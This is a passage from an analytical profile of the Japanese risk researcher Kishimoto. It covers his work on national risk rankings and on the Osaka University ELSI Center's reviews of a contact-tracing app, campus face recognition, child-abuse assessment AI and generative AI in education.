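Kishimoto's answer is roughly that the pretence does harm too. He told a nuclear safety symposium in September 2020, in a talk titled *科学技術イノベーションとエマージングリスク*, that it is an illusion to think scientific facts alone can decide policy. His examples were the safety of reactors, the presence of active faults and, again, the height of seawalls. *Anzen kijun wa dono yō ni deki te ki ta ka*, a journal piece by one of the 2014 book's four authors, describes the harm in more detail. It says that people who believe limits are purely scientific think anything within a limit is completely safe and anything beyond it completely dangerous, and then overreact when the media report that something has failed to meet a standard.

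That is a fair case against false certainty, but it does not show that people trust a limit more once they have seen how officials arrived at it. Murakami describes the most encouraging example. After the accident, consumers and farmers in the city of Kashiwa negotiated their own limit for radioactive caesium in local food, 20 becquerels per kilogram, against a national limit of 100. Everyone could see that the number was a compromise, and they accepted it anyway. But because this limit was stricter than the national one, it would be a harder test to ask residents to agree openly to a looser limit, or to a lower seawall.

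### Ranking the nation's risks

At the University of Tokyo, Kishimoto also worked on how a country should compare unrelated risks. He belonged to a group that wanted a Japanese counterpart to the World Economic Forum's yearly report on global risks. According to the Policy Alternatives Research Institute's *National-Risk Landscape / Assessment*, the aims included getting ministries to manage risk together and raising public awareness of it.

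*Risk Landscape in Japan* (Mikuniya, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2014) describes the first survey, which Kishimoto wrote with five others. They added risks of their own, such as population decline, to the forum's and ended up with 101. Respondents gave each risk two scores from 1 to 5, one for how likely it was to affect Japan within ten years and one for how bad the effect would be. The group had about a week in March 2014 to run the survey, and got 46 replies from the just over 100 people they asked.

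It also asked how likely Japan was to be the source of each risk, which caused confusion. Respondents seem to have treated this as the question about domestic risks and the other question as the one about foreign risks, so the authors had to change their scoring afterwards. They called the survey a trial run. For the second survey, in August and September, they cut the list to 67 risks, asked about the source separately and got 169 replies. The Policy Alternatives Research Institute dates the second report to January 2015.

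| Rank | March 2014 | August–September 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major earthquake | Major earthquake |
| 2 | Insecure energy supply | Cyberattack |
| 3 | Low birth rate and ageing | Major tsunami |
| 4 | Conflict with neighbouring countries | Failure to deal with low birth rate and ageing |
| 5 | Major tsunami | Harm from population decline |

The group ranked the risks by multiplying their scores for likelihood and impact. In their second report, Mikuniya and colleagues describe the product as a notional total of risk over ten years, but warn that the scores are not strict measurements. A score of 4 on a five-point scale is not twice a score of 2 in the way that 4 life-years are twice 2. Multiplying can also give a rare disaster a low rank. Respondents rated a breakdown in relations with the United States third for impact but second from last for likelihood, so it came 27th overall.

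These were informed opinions, and recent news influenced some of them. Record storms, floods and snow rose to fourth place for likelihood in the second survey, and the authors suspected that the floods since March had contributed. Pandemics came 34th of 67, less than six years before Covid-19 arrived. Ebola was spreading in West Africa at the time of the survey, but the pandemic score had hardly changed since March. A ranking like this helps show what experts worry about and which ministries ought to talk to each other, but it is a poor basis for dividing up a budget, which was the purpose of Kishimoto's earlier figures.

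Listing earthquakes, cyberattacks and ageing together fits the "all-hazards approach", which means preparing for every kind of danger within one system instead of planning for each separately. In August 2014 Kishimoto and his colleagues gave a talk in Taipei on introducing the approach into Japan's handling of national risks. He discussed it again in 2016, alongside regulatory science, in the magazine of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan.

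The need for it is clearest when one disaster sets off another. NII's grant database lists two articles by Kishimoto, from 2014 and 2017, on "Natech" accidents, which are industrial accidents triggered by natural disasters. The Fukushima Daiichi accident, in which an earthquake and tsunami disabled a nuclear plant, was one. In the subtitle of the 2017 article, he called Natech a threat that grows as society changes.

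Kishimoto wrote about Fukushima again in 2017, in the chapter *Public Attitudes and Institutional Changes in Japan following Nuclear Accidents*. It appeared in *Policy Shock*, a book comparing how industrial democracies respond to crises. Those responses range from cosmetic changes that hide inaction to new institutions and tighter standards. Kishimoto set Fukushima in a long history, drawing on government opinion polls going back to 1968, reports on Chernobyl and on Japan's 1999 criticality accident, and a survey of attitudes a year after an accident at the Mihama plant.

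### Risks without a rulebook

From about 2017, Kishimoto wrote increasingly about emerging risks, which established rules and data do not yet cover. In 2018 he wrote in an insurance journal about spotting them early, and he returned to the subject twice in 2020. This interest fits his complaint about hurried safety rules, because officials who notice a risk sooner have time to work through an impact analysis before the public demands a number.

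New technology is only one source of such risks. Taniguchi (谷口, 2012), Kishimoto's co-author on the surveys, also counted familiar technologies and substances in which scientists discover a new danger, and risks that society had accepted or dealt with until its values or structure changed. A change in values is especially awkward for a risk assessor because the hazard and the exposure may be the same as before. Under the definition in the 2014 book, a change in which risks the public considers unacceptable is enough to make something unsafe.

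In the second survey, "unexpected effects of using big data" ranked 51st of 67. The description given to respondents covered both the misuse of anonymised personal data and privacy rules strict enough to hold back new industries. Three years later, Kishimoto moved to Osaka to work on that problem.

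## The ELSI Center and his work on data and AI

Kishimoto's case for the ELSI Center starts from his old complaint that Japan writes safety rules in a hurry after something goes wrong. In the center's 2021 interview, he said that people can often predict the problems of a new technology, but nobody deals with them until one occurs. Regulators then make rules to prevent that problem from happening again, even if it was extremely rare. Some developers avoid studying safety because critics treat the study itself as a sign that the technology is dangerous.

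Fear can also stop a project early. In slides on the centre's first three years, Kishimoto imagined managers who ask "what if something happens?", recall old scandals, check what the ministries and their competitors are doing, and suspend research until everything is clear. Products at AIST had stalled in much the same way. He traced both failures to a lack of social technology, the tools and know-how for fitting an invention into society. He thinks researchers should develop it alongside the invention. Ideally an ELSI team would join every project at the start, though he admits this is difficult in practice.

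Kishimoto put eight questions to any new technology in a September 2020 talk, and he was still using them in 2025:

- Is it safe?
- Could someone misuse it?
- Does it comply with current law?
- Does it benefit individuals or society?
- Will society accept it?
- Who is responsible if something goes wrong?
- Does it protect privacy and personal data?
- Does it create discrimination or unfairness?

Kishimoto's work on chemicals had prepared him for the questions about safety and benefit, but a figure such as the cost per life-year saved is of little help in answering the others.

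### Ethics, law and public opinion

Japanese life scientists had used "ELSI" loosely, either for bioethics or for everything except the technology. In a 2020 talk on the centre's aims, published in 2022, Kishimoto said that the centre would apply the thirty-year-old term to every field and keep its three parts separate. By ethics he means the norms people should rely on, which ideally form the basis of law. These norms are stable in the short term but can change over time. The "social" part is roughly public opinion, which can change quickly.

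The distinction helps to explain two kinds of trouble. A company can obey the law and still face a public outcry, or the public may be ready for something that the law forbids or lawmakers never foresaw, as happened with home-sharing and drones. In the second case, companies used to give up, but Kishimoto thinks they can lobby to change the law, or propose new ethical principles if none exist. The ELSI Center's *What is ELSI?* (2020), which he wrote for the opening, gives the right to privacy as an older example of a new norm, an idea that arose from the spread of cameras in the late nineteenth century.

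Kishimoto advises companies to rely mainly on ethics, since the law lags behind technology and public opinion is unstable. But using same-sex marriage and the death penalty as examples, he also says that society has to accept a change before ethical norms change, and that ethical norms have to change before the law does. In the long run, ethics therefore depends on the same public opinion he considers unstable. This makes his advice harder to follow, because a company facing an outcry can't easily tell whether it is a passing mood or the start of a new norm.

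Kishimoto also says that many companies have no person or department responsible for ethics. He has suggested appointing a chief ethics officer, giving the job to an existing department such as legal affairs, setting up an outside panel, or training the whole staff.

### Staff, training and company work

The ELSI Center has three divisions. One studies methods and governance, another runs joint projects with researchers and companies, and the third passes citizens' views on to industry and government. In March 2025 Kishimoto counted three division heads and 20 other members, in fields from robot law and face recognition to clinical philosophy and musicology. In his 2020 talk on the centre's aims, he said that many of its members, himself included, had careers so complicated that introducing themselves was a chore.

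All three divisions share the training work. The centre helps teach graduate students and selected high-school pupils, and in October 2022 it launched an online course for business people on data use. When Kishimoto described the centre's aims in 2020, its members were still debating what an "ELSI specialist" needs to know.

By March 2025 the centre had done ten joint or commissioned research projects with nine companies. These tend to produce documents and procedures such as privacy policies, AI principles, checklists and rules for ethics review. The centre has also carried out privacy impact assessments, which examine, before a project goes ahead, how its handling of personal data could affect people. For the subway operator Osaka Metro, it joined the advertising company Dentsu in a study group that met ten times between June and November 2020. Osaka Metro then adopted five principles for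 personal data: obey the law and respect human rights, respect customers' wishes, manage data safely, be transparent, and keep reviewing its practice. Few companies would object to any of these, so the test of their effect is whether Osaka Metro ever gave up a profitable use of data because of them.

The partnership with Mercari, which runs an online marketplace for second-hand goods, went further. Joint research began in September 2020, and in January 2025 the two sides announced a joint institute inside the ELSI Center, due to open that July. The university already had 24 such institutes with companies, but this would be its first in the humanities and social sciences. Its stated aim is to use these fields to show the way to a society in which every kind of value circulates, which sounds more promotional than scholarly. Kishimoto also co-wrote, with three others, a paper on lessons from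 Mercari Education in *ELSI NOTE*, the center's working paper series.

### Ten questions about a contact-tracing app

The centre was less than a month old when it took on its first public controversy. In mid-April 2020 the volunteer group Code for Japan announced that it was developing a phone app to warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Kishimoto and Fumiko Kudo, a think-tank researcher about to join the centre, asked themselves what they would want to know before installing it. On 30 April, when there was almost no information about the app, Kishimoto and Kudo (2020), in *接触追跡技術とELSIに関する10の視点*, advised users to check ten things:

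1. What the app is for
2. Whether its use is voluntary
3. What a "contact" alert means and how accurate it is
4. What the app can and cannot do
5. How it uses their data
6. Whether the data is secure
7. Who can see which data
8. What happens to people who cannot use it
9. What to do after an alert
10. Whether outside experts check the system

Each point came with more detailed questions. An app is not really voluntary, for example, if shops turn away people who don't have it.

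In a second version on 12 May, Kishimoto and Kudo added three requests to the developers and government. They asked for a clear statement of the app's purpose, a published review of the whole system, including any linked databases, and public education on what "close contact" meant, with safeguards against discrimination. The final version came out on 18 June, the day before the government released its app, COCOA. In it, they used the official documents to mark which points the government had dealt with and which it had not. The English version, *10 perspectives on COVID-19 Contact-Confirming Application (COCOA)* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2020), concluded that the government had covered much of the technology itself, but that a considerable number of questions about the app's background and what would happen after its release were still open.

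They also wrote that it should be possible to protect privacy and control the disease without trading one off against the other. But some of their own questions suggest otherwise. Data from health workers could make the alerts more accurate but would put privacy at greater risk. If the app told users when a contact took place, they could remember whether they had worn a mask, but they could also guess more easily who was infected. Kishimoto had spent years arguing that people should face such trade-offs openly, yet he and Kudo were too quick to assume these could be avoided.

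The first version had sensible advice for anyone who found ten questions exhausting, which was to follow an organisation or expert they trusted. Patients do this when they take medicine without knowing how it works, because they can rely on professional qualifications and codes of conduct. The app needed something similar, so Kishimoto and Kudo asked its developers to guarantee at least the tenth point. The list got press attention after Kishimoto presented it at the Japan National Press Club in August. It is unclear whether the list changed the app, since the final version records what the government had dealt with but not why.

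In the September talk, at an event for patients about regenerative medicine, Kishimoto drew more general lessons from the app. He said developers should describe the alternatives to their technology and put figures on its risks and benefits. They should also count the risk of doing nothing, meaning the benefits people lose if nobody introduces it. This advice reflects his earlier work as an economist studying chemical risks.

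### Face recognition at his own university

In December 2023 the centre, which had already published two reviews of biometric technology, learned from a press release that Osaka University was introducing face recognition at its entrances. About ten people then spent three months on a risk assessment, scoring each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and for impact, before and after countermeasures. The centre published the results, and staff presented them at an online briefing for the university. Since then the centre has met the office in charge of the system every two weeks.

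The episode exposed a gap in the rules. Kishimoto pointed out that the university's ethics review covers research but not teaching or administration. He had already said in his profile for the Japan Science and Technology Agency that he wanted to close a similar gap between medical and non-medical uses of data by assessing the risks in advance.

The centre was founded to catch problems early but missed this one on its own campus, although the regular meetings should make a repeat less likely. His work on digital twins started earlier in the development process. The ELSI team of Osaka University's D3 Center and PRIMe has set up a panel of citizens, as possible future users, to discuss the technology while researchers are still developing it.

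### A child's death and a score of 39%

In September 2025 Kishimoto, still signing as the centre's director, reviewed two Japanese AI tools for assessing child abuse with Kudo. The tools were meant to help staff at child guidance centres, the public offices that can temporarily remove a child from home, usually for up to two months. Press coverage had given the impression that both tools had failed, so *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (Kishimoto and Kudo 2025) went back to the public records.

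The better-known case was in Mie Prefecture, where a nursery school reported in February 2022 that a young girl might be suffering abuse. Staff at the child guidance centre decided not to remove her from home, because her bruises were slight and her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. They ran the AI tool the next day, and it gave a figure of 39%, the share of similar past cases in which staff had removed the child. The figure stayed the same for over a year because staff could not get another meeting with the family. The girl died in May 2023, aged four, and police arrested her mother the following month.

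Many reports implied that the staff had left the girl at home because of the 39%, but the staff had made that decision before they saw the figure. A review committee that met 15 times mentioned AI in only two places in its report. It found that staff had hardly used the tool, and recommended improving it and using it more. Kishimoto and Kudo concluded that AI had become a "scapegoat" and that this had drawn attention away from the human decision.

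They also mention that child guidance centres often cannot remove a child because their shelters are full. The two shelters in Mie had room for 35 children. If a lack of beds kept some children at home in the past, the 39% figure partly reflects the number of beds and understates how often staff thought a child needed to leave.

The other tool belonged to the national Children and Families Agency, which had spent about 1 billion yen on it. Staff entered answers to 91 questions, and a system trained on about 5,000 case records produced scores from 0 to 100. The agency tested it on 100 past cases. Managers at the child guidance centres thought the score was too high in 13 cases and too low in 41, and in 8 the range was too wide to be useful. One reason was that staff could record that a child had an injury but not how bad it was.

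Sakamaki (2025), in *Lessons from a Japanese fiasco on AI tool for child abuse detection*, described the outcome as a delay to the national rollout. Kishimoto and Kudo likewise stressed that the agency had not abandoned AI, since it planned to develop a tool that works from written notes. The agency had designed the first tool before ChatGPT appeared, when language models were not yet in wide use. Kishimoto and Kudo questioned the government's priorities more than the technology. Over 90% of the child guidance centres that replied to a December 2020 survey did not analyse the data they already had, and the two suspected that fixing this first would have been more useful.

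Kishimoto and Kudo's main proposal is an "ELSI of withdrawal". Before a project begins, officials should agree on the conditions for continuing or stopping it, and on how to record the lessons if it fails. They think this is especially necessary in Japan, where the civil service assumes it does not make mistakes and stopping a project can damage an official's career. It is a good idea, but they did not say what the conditions should be. For the agency's tool, for example, someone would have had to decide in advance how many wrong scores out of 100 were too many.

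### Generative AI in schools

The centre surveyed the problems of generative AI less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, in *An overview of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues (ELSI)* (Katirai, Ide and Kishimoto, 2023). Since then Kishimoto has written most about education. Other countries adopted data-driven teaching tools before Japan did, including tools designed to infer pupils' emotions or concentration. Wakabayashi and Kishimoto (2025) argued in *ケースから考える教育データ EdTech の ELSI* that Japan could use those countries' experience to prepare for the same problems.

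In August 2025 Wakabayashi and Kishimoto published *生成AIの教育への導入のELSI（倫理的・法的・社会的課題）を考えるための国内外ケース集*, a collection of cases on generative AI in education. They found that many of the existing disputes were about cheating. At the University of California, a detection tool wrongly flagged a student's essay as AI-written. The file's editing history cleared her, but a record of the investigation remained, and she had to disclose it when applying to law schools. Detectors can also be biased. Liang and colleagues, cited in the collection, found that such tools flagged 61% of texts by non-native English writers, compared with 5% of those by native speakers.

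The evidence on learning was mixed. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised with an unrestricted AI tutor did better at first, but in an exam without it they did worse than students who had never used one. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers avoided this harm but did not raise exam results.

Wakabayashi and Kishimoto concluded that schools need to protect students from unfair accusations, because students are the weaker party. They also wrote that nobody can stop generative AI from entering education, and hoped this would start a debate about which parts of teaching AI could take over but should not. The claim that nobody can stop it fits poorly with the "ELSI of withdrawal" that Kishimoto proposed less than four weeks later. A school that has found a tool harmful needs to be able to stop using it, even if generative AI is popular elsewhere.

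Kishimoto's own paper from the same year, *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is more practical. He argued that older AI systems only analysed students, while generative AI makes them users, which widens both the risks and the benefits. His main concerns were bias, false output, privacy violations and copyright infringement. Schools could set conditions when they buy AI products and ask AI companies to sign pledges. Schools would also need their own policies and training for teachers and students.

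The AI risks he writes about mostly involve harm to identifiable people from a system that someone has chosen to use. The case notes on schools and child abuse do not discuss loss of control over AI or catastrophic risk. In May 2025, Japan passed an AI law that aims to make it the "friendliest country" for developing and using AI, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). No known statement by Kishimoto addresses this law or AI agents. Kudo later wrote about chatbots without him, examining in *AI相談・通報・事件報道をめぐる論点整理* (2026) a case in which someone's consultation with a chatbot led to a report to the police, news coverage and online abuse.

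### Servants of the sciences?

Some Japanese scholars think ELSI is the wrong frame for this work. A group of researchers in science and technology studies made this case shortly before April 2021, when a revised science and technology law was due to take effect. The revision extended the law to innovation and, for the first time, to the humanities and social sciences. The group expected this to bring funding, but on the government's terms. Officials treated ELSI as a set of problems for social scientists to solve so that inventions could reach the public smoothly.

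The group objected that this makes ethics an extra, separate from the real science, and lets scientists leave it to somebody else. They wanted social scientists to collaborate and have influence over what gets made. They did not recommend refusing the work, because scholars in other fields would accept it. But they had seen a similar opportunity go wrong in the 2000s, when the government funded "interactive" science communication. Their field grew quickly, but much of the activity was still experts explaining science to the public. They warned that their field would become "a defanged tiger" if the same thing happened with ELSI.

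Kishimoto had heard much of this before, when he and his colleagues were planning the centre and some worried that it would make them servants of the sciences. In his 2020 talk on the centre's aims, he agreed that there was some truth in this but said the humanities could achieve nothing if scientists ignored them. His approach was to act the servant while bringing in the values of the humanities, and to get far enough inside a project to influence its direction. He also acknowledged a conflict of interest, since a social scientist who works for a large technology project can't easily say that it should stop, and may have to choose between integrity and a career.

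His position is less clear on whether ELSI relieves scientists of responsibility. At a symposium in December 2019 he listed five misconceptions about ELSI, including that scientists can leave it to the humanities. But in the 2021 interview he said it was impossible for researchers and engineers to study these issues and plan a technology's introduction in detail, so the centre should take on the job. This division of labour is reasonable, but it is close to the arrangement the critics feared.

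The centre's record partly answers the critics. Kishimoto and Kudo criticised the government's preparations for COCOA the day before its release, and later told officials to plan for stopping their own AI projects, but both times they were commenting from outside. In his accounts of the company work, Kishimoto describes guidelines, assessments and training, but no project that the centre advised a partner to drop. He wrote in 2020 that ELSI researchers must devise ways to prevent conflicts of interest, but he does not explain in these accounts how the centre does so when a company is paying. The most convincing reply to the critics would be a published case in which a paying partner stopped a project on the centre's advice.
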